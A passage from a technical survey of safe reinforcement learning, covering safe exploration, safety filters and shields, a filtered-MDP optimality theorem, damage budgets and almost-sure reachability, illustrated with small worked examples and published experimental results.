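$$2D\left(\frac{2}{\rho}\right)^{D}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$ and $D=5$, this quantity is 32 million. The paper leaves open whether the exponential growth in $D$ is necessary. A learner can avoid this growth if it only has to certify that the policy reaches the target, not produce this particular proof. In a finite MDP, a policy reaches the target with probability one from every state exactly when every state has a possible path to it, so estimating the support is enough.

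Some methods rely on a quantity other than $\rho$. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the "recurrence time", which measures how fast a policy converges to meeting its requirement. Like $\rho$, the recurrence time limits how long the effect of a rare transition can stay hidden.

The kind of access a learner has also matters. Yang and colleagues let their learner sample any state-action pair, which strengthens their impossibility result. For a positive result, such as the bound for the barrier learner, the same access is an extra assumption. Outside a simulator, testing D's only action means placing the agent in a state where damage is certain and repairing it afterwards. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) describes how verification methods have gradually reduced such requirements. An early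 algorithm needed to restart from states other than the initial one, and to know the number of states and the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. Later algorithms need to know only the minimum transition probability.

### Learning without causing damage

All these learners may cause damage while they collect data. Suppose instead that the learner must avoid damage with probability one throughout training, in every environment that fits what it knows. At B, it considers trying "fast" for the first time. Everything it has seen so far is possible in two environments, one where "fast" is harmless and one where it can cause damage.

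Let $h$ be the learner's history so far, and let $q$ be the probability that it now tries "fast". If "fast" causes damage with probability $p$ in the second environment, the chance of damage there is at least

$$\mathbb{P}(h)\,q\,p.$$

The first and last factors are positive, so $q$ must be zero. The learner can't try "fast" in the harmless environment either, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. The same argument applies to actions whose damage comes later. A learner that must never cause damage can therefore take only actions that are safe in every environment consistent with its prior knowledge and observations. With no prior knowledge, the agent at A has no permitted action, since it would have to know that even standing still is safe.

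Knowing $\rho$ does not help here. If $\rho$ is 0.001 and another robot has already tried "fast" 2,995 times without damage, the second environment would still produce such a record 5 per cent of the time. The learner therefore cannot rule that environment out, and must still set $q$ to zero because safety must hold with probability one.

Such a learner can still discover new safe actions if its prior knowledge connects them to actions it may already take. Suppose the engineer knows that going right is safe, that the floors at B and C are either both wet or both dry, and that "fast" causes damage only on a wet floor. The agent can then go right, look at the floor at C, and learn whether "fast" is safe without trying it.

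### What can replace trial and error

Most methods for safe exploration start from something the agent already knows to be safe. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) state in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* that safe learning needs at least one known safe control to begin, and that one is enough. The agent then extends its knowledge by assuming that similar situations have similar degrees of safety.

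*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses such a rule. Each state has a numerical safety value, which must be at least a threshold $h$. The value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\ell(z')$ is a lower estimate of the value at a state $z'$, then a state $z$ at distance $d(z,z')$ is safe if

$$\ell(z')-L\,d(z,z')\ge h.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, the estimate at the robot's position is 0.5, and the value can fall by at most $L = 2$ per metre. Every position within 25 centimetres is then safe. The robot can move there, measure again and extend the safe region, as long as it can also return safely. If the engineer sets $L$ too low, the rule may classify an unsafe position as safe. If $L$ is five times too high, the robot can extend the region by only 5 centimetres at a time.

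This method needs a measurement that changes gradually as danger approaches. The yes-or-no damage signal of Castellano and colleagues gives no such warning, because it is 0 after every harmless step, even one that ends a centimetre from a cliff. The robot also can't reach a separate safe area if the only way there leads through unsafe states. Because measurements are noisy, the lower estimates may be wrong, so the 2016 work guarantees only with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the explored region contains only states the robot can safely reach from its starting region.

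Brogat-Motte and colleagues apply similar reasoning to systems that are continuously subject to random disturbances. Their method tries a new control only if a lower estimate of its probability of being safe is at least $1-\varepsilon$. It also estimates whether the system will end in a state from which it can be reset. A batch chemical reactor, for instance, can often be reset only before irreversible reactions begin.

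The safety constraint applies to each moment separately, so a run can be much more likely to leave the safe region at some point than at any given moment. If the system is outside the region with probability 0.01 at each of 50 moments, and each failing run fails at only one moment, half of all runs fail. The confidence bounds require a known limit on how irregular the safety function is. Overestimating this limit preserves safety but slows exploration.

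A model of the system can also replace trial and error, even if it is only approximate. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a rough model, which may come from a simulator or recorded data, and a known limit on its error. They draw many versions of the dynamics that fit the available data, and require each new policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them. If each version has probability $q$ of being close enough to the true dynamics, the number of versions needed for at least one to be close with confidence $1-\delta$ is

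$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

This is the same formula as for clean trials, with $q$ in place of the damage rate. If $q=0.001$, the method needs 2,995 versions for 95 per cent confidence. The versions are simulated, so running more of them takes computing time but causes no damage. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, and they also tested the method on a real robot.

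Their guarantee is that, with high probability, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost below a limit $d$. Individual runs can still cause damage, even when the estimates are correct. The proof also requires an initial policy whose expected cost is at most $d-\Delta$ in every plausible model, for some positive $\Delta$. Costs are never negative, so no policy can meet this condition if $d=0$, and the theorem does not cover the almost-sure constraint. The same lack of room below the limit makes Vaswani and colleagues' bound for expected-cost constraints infinite.

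An engineer can instead supply a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes a simple controller and a region in which this controller can keep the system forever, whatever the disturbances. Before the agent acts, the method estimates the probability that the backup could return the system to that region within a set number of steps without entering an unsafe state. If this probability is too low, the backup takes over at once.

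Inside the region, the backup's guarantee is as strict as an almost-sure constraint. Once the agent leaves, safety depends on a learned model's predictions and holds only with high probability. Goodall and Belardinelli divide the permitted risk among the steps, so a total risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps allows 0.00001 per step. The agent can learn the dynamics outside the region, but the engineer must know enough about the system beforehand to find the region and the controller.

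*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a safety filter from data. Most safety filters require the engineer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. This one estimates a range for each of them and permits exactly the policies whose probability of staying safe meets a chosen threshold under the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee for the real system holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

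### Exploring everything or only what the task needs

Safe exploration can also be a separate stage that ignores rewards. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method always tests the point with the highest uncertainty among those estimated to be safe, and stops when that uncertainty falls below a threshold. An engineer can then use the results to check controls for any later task.

Much of this information may be irrelevant to the task. Suppose the reward at C in the two-route example is 20 instead of 5, and the agent knows the rewards and where each action leads if nothing goes wrong. Going right would be worth 18, while going left would be worth at most 9, even if "fast" were harmless. The agent therefore needs to test only "right" and C's action. With $\rho=0.01$ and 95 per cent confidence for each pair, that takes 598 clean trials in a simulator. Testing all seven pairs would take about 1,300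 samples on average and cause damage twice.

The rewards affect which actions are worth testing, even though they do not affect which actions are safe. This is an argument against learning safety first, but the safe actions can still be defined and computed separately from the optimal ones.

Vignola and colleagues similarly object that methods that finish exploring before they pursue reward may sacrifice performance early in training. Their algorithm requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does so, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative one.

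An agent may still need to explore beyond its immediate task. Vignola and colleagues note that an agent which explores only where high reward seems possible may never extend its known safe region far enough to include the best policy. For example, a robot may need to inspect a corridor that offers no reward before it can safely reach a room that does.

An agent that explores only for the current task may also have to explore again when the task changes. If the reward at C falls back to 5, going right is worth only 4.5, and the possible 9 from going left makes "fast" worth testing after all.

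## Finding the best policy inside the safe set

Training an agent for reward alone and blocking known unsafe actions afterwards can miss the best safe policy. In the two-route example, training gives "left" a value of 8.91 and "right" a value of 4.5. Blocking removes "shortcut" at A and "fast" at B, but "left" is safe and keeps its value of 8.91. The agent therefore goes left, has to go slow because "fast" is blocked, and earns a total of 1.8. The best safe policy goes right and earns 4.5.

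The value of "left" is wrong because it still includes a reward of 10 that the agent can no longer collect. The loss would be larger if C gave a reward of 9.8 instead of 5. Going right would then be worth 8.82, but the agent would still go left, which would be worth only 1.8.

To avoid this, the safety rule has to apply during training. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues describe how to adapt the target when some actions are off limits. The maximum covers only the safe actions:

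$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a').$$

With this target, "left" is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the agent goes right. An agent that has trained without the rule doesn't have to restart training. If each update closes a tenth of the gap to the target, and the agent's estimate for "slow" is already 2, ten more updates lower its estimate for "left" from 8.91 to 4.28, below its estimate for "right".

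### The filtered MDP

Oh and colleagues put the safety rule into the environment, so that the learning algorithm needs no change. Their perfect safety filter $\phi$ takes a state in the safe set and a proposed action, and returns the action to execute. The returned action is always safe, and it is the proposed action itself whenever that is safe. In the filtered MDP, the states are those in the safe set, and the transitions and rewards are

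$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The agent may propose anything, and it observes the reward and next state that follow from the executed action. Suppose the filter in the two-route example replaces "shortcut" with "right" and "fast" with "slow". The best values are then:

| Proposed action | Executed action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | left | 1.8 |
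| A, right | right | 4.5 |
| A, shortcut | right | 4.5 |
| B, fast | slow | 2 |
| B, slow | slow | 2 |
| C, only action | only action | 5 |

The theorem of Oh and colleagues has three parts:

- **Safe learning.** The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses and however poor its policies are.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with fixed transitions and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
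- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original MDP.

Safe learning holds because every executed action keeps the agent in the safe set. Convergence holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. For optimality, the proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the agent maximises over everything it can propose:

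$$V(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))\,V(s')\Big].$$

As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through all the safe actions and no others, because every output is safe and every safe action is its own output. The maximum is therefore the same as

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

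which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the best safe policy. The discount ensures that this equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same best value. Any policy that runs through the filter also executes the same actions in both problems and earns the same return, so a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in one is a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the other.

The choice of replacement does not affect the best value. If the filter replaced "shortcut" with "left", "shortcut" would be worth 1.8, and A would still be worth 4.5. The filter could even choose at random, because an average of safe options can never exceed the best of them. Krasowski and colleagues write out the resulting MDP, in which an unsafe proposal has the average reward and average transition probabilities of its possible replacements. A coin toss between "left" and "right" would make "shortcut" worth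 3.15.

An agent can therefore learn without any information about the filter, but it still needs the filter to act safely after training. In the table, "shortcut" ties with "right", so a policy that always proposes "shortcut" is optimal in the filtered MDP. Without the filter, this policy would cause damage in one run in ten.

A penalty for each overridden proposal would break the tie. In theory any positive penalty is enough, because an overridden proposal never earns more than the best safe action. A penalty for damage had to exceed 490 to deter an agent at A from going left and fast. But training usually stops before the estimates are exact, so an agent trained with the penalty for overridden proposals may still propose unsafe actions.

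### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists and is available before training starts. In a finite MDP, the barrier function $B^*$ defines such a filter, which permits every state-action pair where $B^*$ is 0 and replaces any other action with a fixed safe one. The filter must also stay the same during training. Otherwise, the agent's rewards and transitions would change with it, and the usual convergence proofs would no longer apply.

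Every training run must start in the safe set, because no filter can help an agent that starts at D. The original transitions and rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. For continuous problems, Oh and colleagues add technical conditions, including that the safe set is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. When the set is closed, the next state is in it with probability one exactly when no possible next state lies outside it.

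Convergence also depends on the chosen algorithm's conditions. Q-learning, for example, needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and an agent that keeps trying every state-action pair. Oh and colleagues point out that such conditions must hold in the filtered MDP as well. Their theorem describes the limit of training but does not bound how long training takes.

### Earlier proofs

Oh and colleagues present their result as the first proof that safety filtering need not reduce an agent's eventual performance, though several earlier results come close to showing this.

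In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) already solved the problem in two stages. They compute the most permissive winning strategy in a game against an opponent, then let the agent learn from rewards which permitted moves to make. For a class of simple safety requirements, they prove that the result is both safe and optimal. Their setting is narrower because the game has finitely many states and a strategy's value is the reward it earns against the worst possible opponent. Junges and colleagues used a similar two-stage approach for MDPs.

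A shield is a safety filter that an engineer computes in advance by solving a safety game. Bloem and other researchers proposed the idea in 2015 to enforce safety rules on running systems, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that the shield and the MDP together form another MDP, so algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield. This is essentially the convergence part of the later theorem. The result requires the learner to see any internal state the shield has, and a post-posed shield to choose its replacements by a fixed rule.

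Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks no more than its model of the environment requires. For a finite MDP with an exact model, the best shielded policy is as good as the best safe one. Their paper does not prove this, but it follows from the same comparison of Bellman equations.

Castellano and colleagues proved convergence to the best safe values without assuming a filter. Their algorithm draws one sample at a time from a simulator and uses it to update first the barrier function and then $Q$. It then adds the barrier to $Q$, which sets the value of every flagged pair to $-\infty$. In a finite MDP, with suitable step sizes, the estimates converge with probability one to the correct values for safe pairs and to $-\infty$ for unsafe ones.

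Until it flags "fast", this learner overvalues "left", as the agent in the opening example does. But with probability one, it flags every unsafe pair after finitely many samples. Its updates are then ordinary Q-learning on the safe pairs, which converges from any finite starting values. The drawback is that the learner has to cause damage to discover which pairs to flag.

Oh and colleagues cite neither Wen and colleagues nor Castellano and colleagues. They discuss shields but distinguish them from safety filters because engineers compute shields on a simplified model with finitely many states. They also mention two works on optimality under a safety monitor or safeguard, but object that neither identifies the largest safe set.

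Their claim to be first is therefore too broad. They add a proof that covers continuous states and actions, any convergent algorithm, and a filter that the agent cannot see. The question was still open in that generality when Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the field, since they called for more theory on how safety mechanisms affect convergence to an optimal policy.

### Filters that make mistakes

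If a filter is too strict and wrongly blocks "right", the best value at A falls from 4.5 to 1.8. The agent is still safe as long as every permitted action leads only to states that also have a permitted action. The optimality proof still works with "permitted" in place of "safe", so the agent finds the best policy the filter allows.

How much value is lost by wrongly blocking an action depends on the rewards. In the two-route example, blocking "left" doesn't reduce the value at A, because the best policy does not use it. If the reward at C fell from 5 to 1, blocking "right" would have no effect on that value, and blocking "left" would reduce it from 1.8 to 0.9. An engineer who builds one filter for many tasks therefore can't tell from the filter alone how much value its mistakes will lose.

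The number of actions a controller permits does not determine how good its best policy is. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) computes controllers that leave as many choices open as possible when the engineer knows each transition probability only as a range. It gives every permitted state-action pair equal weight, so it counts blocking "left" and blocking "right" as equally bad, although blocking one loses no value and blocking the other loses 2.7.

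Strict filters often result from incomplete knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and the outflow may be zero. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds could add 6 litres. If the inflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve would be safe at up to 96 litres. The shield would then block some safe actions, even though it blocks only those that could be unsafe given what the engineer knows.

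Wen and colleagues measured the effect of strictness. In their experiment, a robot on a three-by-three grid earns a reward of 1 whenever it stands diagonally next to another robot. It must avoid collisions and keep returning to one of two corners. A counter limits its moves between visits, and a higher limit permits more behaviour.

| Counter limit | Best learned value | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|
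| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 550,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 |

With a discount of 0.9, no strategy can earn more than 10. A version without a counter, which had to use a fixed set of permitted moves in each position, reached only 5.74. Learning took much longer under the looser limits, partly because a higher limit makes the counter add more states.

A filter that is too lax does not guarantee safety. If it wrongly permits "fast", the agent learns to go left and then fast, and one run in a hundred ends in damage. Wrongly permitting "shortcut" does less harm. The agent might try it during training, but would stop choosing it after learning that it earns only 0.9.

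Training for reward thus steers the agent towards any of the filter's mistakes that yield high reward. A test that samples actions at random can miss this. A filter that errs on one pair in a thousand may look accurate, but if that pair is as rewarding as "fast", a trained agent will take it on every run.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways to enforce a safety rule. Masking lets the agent choose only safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action the agent proposes for a random safe one or the output of a failsafe controller. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one proposed. If the mechanism recognises every safe action, the best achievable value is the same under all three.

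Masking, replacement and projection can still affect learning differently. In the two-route example, a masked agent has four state-action pairs to evaluate. An agent with replacement has six, because it also has to learn what happens when it proposes "shortcut" or "fast". Projection tends to execute actions at the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution.

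When the filter overrides an action, the agent can learn by pairing the reward with either the action it proposed, as the filtered MDP assumes, or the action the filter executed. Using the executed action is risky for on-policy methods, which assume that their data come from the agent's current policy. In the experiments, this harmed one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three mechanisms on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. None of the agents with a safety mechanism violated the constraints, but the agents without one did during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

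Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions. Penalising overrides improved both replacement and projection, and on the quadrotor it raised their average reward above that of the unprotected agents. However, the test problems were small, and the comparison put masking at a disadvantage. For continuous actions, the available masking method required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. This restriction can exclude many safe actions.

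### Evidence on performance

To test the optimality result directly, one has to know the best safe value. Wen and colleagues provide such a case with two robots on a four-by-four grid, where the only safety rule is to avoid collisions. If the robot needs at least $k$ moves to reach a diagonal position, it can earn at most

$$\frac{0.9^{k}}{1-0.9}.$$

For $k$ from 0 to 3, the limits are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. After 320,000 iterations, the learned values matched them, so the agent had found the best safe strategy.

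Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In Goal, a car must reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, the car must drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. They compared two filters, both built from a neural network that estimates safety.

The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car nearly stops within 100 steps without a collision. The baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a filter, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected cost. The main comparison covers the first 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds for each method. CPO also ran for longer, until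 it converged.

The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered agents reached about the same return as SAC, while CPO took much longer to get there. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter got a clearly higher return than all the others.

These results show that filtering need not reduce performance in practice, but they don't test the theorem closely, because both filters make errors and the best safe return is unknown. The rollout-based filter blocks some safe actions if its fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, and the value-based filter permits some unsafe actions.

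The result on Circle shows that SAC had not found the best policy, because an agent without a filter can choose any policy that a filtered agent can execute, so its best possible return cannot be lower. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and reported the one with the best combination of return and violations, which makes that filter look somewhat better.

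Castellano and colleagues tested Q-learning with a learned barrier on their simulated robot in a room with an obstacle. The robot had to cross the room to a target. At every step, it lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target. It gained 100 points for arriving and lost 100 for a collision. A standard Q-learning agent received the same rewards but had no barrier.

| Training episodes | Successful runs with the barrier | Successful runs without it |
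|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| 50,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

The agent with the barrier also usually arrived in fewer steps. It is unclear how far this result generalises. The robot always starts in the same place and its equations of motion contain no randomness, so a fixed, deterministic policy should follow the same path every time. Castellano and colleagues do not explain what varied between the 100 runs, or how many times they trained each agent.

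### Whether filtering speeds up learning

A filter can speed up learning because the agent has fewer actions and states to explore, and because collisions no longer cut its runs short. Alshiekh and colleagues add another way to speed up learning by letting the agent submit a ranked list of three actions. The shield executes the first safe one. If all three are unsafe, the shield chooses a fourth, and the agent updates its estimates for all four after a single step.

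A filter can also slow learning. Krasowski and colleagues note that an agent may learn useful facts about its surroundings from unsafe actions, which the filter blocks. A failsafe controller can skew exploration, because the agent experiences the failsafe action far more often than the alternatives.

In most experiments, filtered agents learned at least as fast as unfiltered ones. Krasowski and colleagues found similar or faster convergence, and better performance at the start of training. Oh and colleagues saw a clear gain from the rollout-based filter on Circle, where the reward for speed pushes the car towards the wall. The gain was smaller on Goal, probably because the shortest path to the target often avoids the obstacles.

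Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents learned faster in a driving task and in the water tank. In Seaquest, a video game about a submarine, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score. On one grid, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overrides found the best path. Krasowski and colleagues, however, found that such penalties helped. In theory, a penalty for overrides does not change the best safe policy, so the difference probably comes from how the agents explored.

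These comparisons usually leave out what it takes to obtain the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their grid and driving shields in about two seconds or less, but they already had a suitable model of the environment. Castellano and colleagues trained their barrier for two million episodes before the task began. Oh and colleagues trained their safety network for two million steps with no filter to prevent collisions, and their violation counts cover only the task training that followed.

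Such a filter saves training steps overall only if engineers reuse it for many tasks. Without a filter, SAC levelled off within 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Even if the filter eliminated task training, an engineer would have to use it for 20 tasks like Goal, or 14 like Circle, to recover the two million steps it required.

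## Constraints that require memory

The safety filters described so far use a list of forbidden actions for each state. Such a list is not enough if a run is allowed a few damaging events, if the agent must eventually reach a goal, or if the agent cannot see which state it is in. In these cases, whether an action is acceptable depends on more than the current state.

### A budget for damage

A warehouse robot may be able to survive five scrapes but not a sixth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues allow for this with a damage budget $\Delta$, the number of damaging events that a run may contain:

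$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N\le\Delta)=1.$$

The example has one state and two actions. "Left" earns a reward of 1, causes damage and returns to the same state. "Right" earns nothing and ends the run. Without discounting, the best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right, for a return of $\Delta$.

An agent without memory can't follow this policy. It goes left with the same probability $q$ every time, so it exceeds the budget with probability $q^{\Delta+1}$, which is positive unless $q=0$. With a budget of 5, an agent that goes left one time in ten exceeds the budget in one run in a million. The only memoryless policy that meets the constraint always goes right and earns nothing.

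Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only its remaining budget $k$, not its whole history. They add $k$ to the state and change the damage signal so that it equals 1 only if damage occurs when $k=0$. In this larger MDP, the agent must again avoid the signal with probability one, so the barrier function, its Bellman equation and the list of forbidden actions all carry over. The list now depends on both the state and the remaining budget.

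One number per state-action pair is enough to store this list, because an action that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one. The minimal budget $k^*(s,a)$ is the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be sure of never overspending. The agent may take the action whenever $k^*(s,a)\le k$. Castellano and colleagues derive the recursion

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big],$$

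where $\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum is there because the budget has to cover the worst possible outcome, and the minimum because the agent chooses its next action.

In the two-action example, "right" needs a budget of 0. "Left" needs a budget of 1, because the agent can switch to "right" after one damaging event. In the two-route example, "shortcut", "fast" and D's action need 1, and the other actions need 0. Damage ends the run in this example, so a budget of 1 allows every action, and the best value at A returns to 8.91.

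### Why the iteration starts from zero

Like the barrier equation, this recursion has several solutions. Adding the same whole number to every entry of a solution produces another solution. If the calculation starts from the wrong guess, it can therefore stop at the wrong numbers, as the two-action example shows for a budget of 5:

| Starting value of every entry | Final entry for "left" | Final entry for "right" | What the agent may do |
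|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | go left five times |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | go left twice |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | nothing |

In the table, the end of the run is a state with its own entry. Fixing that entry at 0 solves the problem in this example but not in general, because harmless loops again leave some entries undetermined.

Starting the iteration from zero always leads to the correct solution, which is the smallest one, because zero is at or below every solution and the iteration rises from there. Similarly, the barrier iteration starts from "everything is safe" and falls to the largest solution.

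The smallest solution is $k^*$. For any solution, suppose an agent always takes the action with the smallest entry. The entry for its chosen action never rises along a run and falls by at least one with every damaging event, so the total damage can't exceed the entry at the start. Therefore no solution can be smaller than $k^*$, which is itself a solution.

If the agent cannot prevent damage from continuing without limit, the entry grows forever. An engineer with a fixed damage budget of $\Delta$ can stop counting at $\Delta+1$, since the action is already forbidden at that value.

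Safety can therefore still be learned separately from reward. The recursion uses neither the rewards nor the sizes of the transition probabilities, and a single table of $k^*$ serves every task and every budget. Learning the table by estimating the support takes no more samples for a large budget than for a small one. A large budget does make it harder to find the best policy, because the larger MDP has $\Delta+1$ copies of each state.

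### The same average damage, with and without a budget

Castellano and colleagues use the two-action example to compare a budget of 5 with limits on expected damage. The agent with the budget goes left exactly five times in every run. The agent they compare it with has no memory, and under an expected-damage limit of $c$ it goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c=5$, this probability is 5/6, and on average the agent suffers five damaging events and earns 5.

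The average return is therefore the same for both agents, but the second agent's damage varies widely between runs. One sixth of its runs have no damage and no return, a third have more than five damaging events, and about one in forty has at least twenty.

In a second version, "left" causes damage with probability 0.6. The agent with the budget goes left until the fifth damaging event, so it always earns at least 5 and averages about 8.3. The memoryless agent under a limit of 5 earns the same on average but nothing in about 11 per cent of runs.

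Castellano and colleagues describe the memoryless policy as optimal under the expected-damage limit. The policy with the budget is also optimal, because it too causes five damaging events on average and obtains the same reward. The stricter constraint therefore does not reduce the reward in this example, although the agent has to count up to five damaging events.

### Damage of different sizes

Some costs vary in size, such as the fuel a vehicle uses on different roads. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) require that the running total of such costs never exceed a budget, with probability one. The agent again has to remember only the running total, but there may be a huge number of possible totals. For example, if an agent makes twenty choices about whether to add a cost, and the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can reach more than a million different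 totals.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) is a special case. They object that knowing the minimal budgets, as Castellano and colleagues do, need not make the best policy easy to find. The objection matters little for yes-or-no damage unless $\Delta$ is very large, because there are only $\Delta+1$ budgets to track.

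With a single budget and a fixed number of steps, only the rewards make the problem difficult. A recursion like the one for $k^*$, with the size of the cost in place of $\mathbf 1_d$, still gives the smallest total cost the agent can guarantee.

With two budgets, finding a safe policy becomes hard too. Suppose a robot has to carry a series of loads and can power each trip from either of two batteries. It can finish only if the loads can be split into two groups, one within each battery's capacity. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any policy that respects both budgets is NP-hard, so separating safety from reward doesn't make the first step easy in this case.

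Finding an approximate answer can take much less computation. McMahan and Zhu round the running totals so there are fewer to track. If the largest possible cost is not too large, this gives an efficient algorithm whose policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget, but may slightly exceed the budget.

### Putting the budget back into the reward

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also add the remaining budget to the state, but they then fold the constraint into the reward. The budget $z$ starts at $d$, and a step with safety cost $l$ changes it to

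$$z'=\frac{z-l}{\gamma_l},$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a discount on safety costs, which they set to 1 in their experiments. While $z$ is at least zero, the agent pays the ordinary cost of the task. Once $z$ is negative, it pays a fixed amount $n$ at every step instead.

If the penalty $n$ is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost also solves the almost-sure problem. Since a learning algorithm can't work with infinite costs, Sootla and colleagues use a finite $n$ and prove that the optimal values converge to those of the problem with infinite $n$ as $n$ grows. But a finite $n$ is an ordinary penalty, which may be too small to deter the agent.

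A very large $n$ also creates problems. On a simulated double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but raising it further to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical difficulties. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also criticises the method, arguing that an almost-sure constraint can cause problems for dynamic programming.

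The method's main advantage is that it changes only the environment, so an engineer can combine it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. On a pendulum swing-up task, three such combinations stayed within the budget in every test run, while methods that limit average cost exceeded it in some runs. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability one, but they tested five trained policies per method on 100 runs each. Even if all five had the same violation rate, 500 clean runs would only rule out rates above about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. On a harder robot task, a few of their runs exceeded the budget.

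Remembering the budget also improved performance on the double pendulum, where an agent without this memory left much of its budget unused. An agent trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 could work with different budgets without retraining.

A change of task requires more learning, because the agent learns one value function that combines the task with the penalty and must learn about safety again when the rewards change. Sootla and colleagues also do not address violations during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) is closer to the approach with $k^*$, since it defines a set of safe actions for each state and remaining budget.

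### Goals that must eventually be reached

Suppose an agent can "wait", which earns 1 and changes nothing, or "go", which earns 0 and takes it to a goal where the run ends. The discount is 0.9, and the agent must reach the goal with probability one. Waiting forever would be worth 10, but the agent would never reach the goal. Waiting $n$ times and then going is worth

$$1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{n-1}=10\,(1-0.9^{n}).$$

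The value is 6.51 for 10 waits, 9.95 for 50 and 9.9997 for 100. It comes arbitrarily close to 10, but no policy that reaches the goal earns exactly 10. An agent earns 10 only if it receives 1 at every step with probability one, which means that it never goes. Waiting one more time before going is always better, so the constrained problem has no best policy.

A random policy can replace the counter. If the agent goes with probability $p$ at every step, it reaches the goal almost surely for any positive $p$, and its value is

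$$\frac{1-p}{0.1+0.9p},$$

or 9.08 for $p=0.01$ and 9.90 for $p=0.001$. This agent reaches the goal almost surely but not surely, so the two requirements differ for goals even in a finite MDP.

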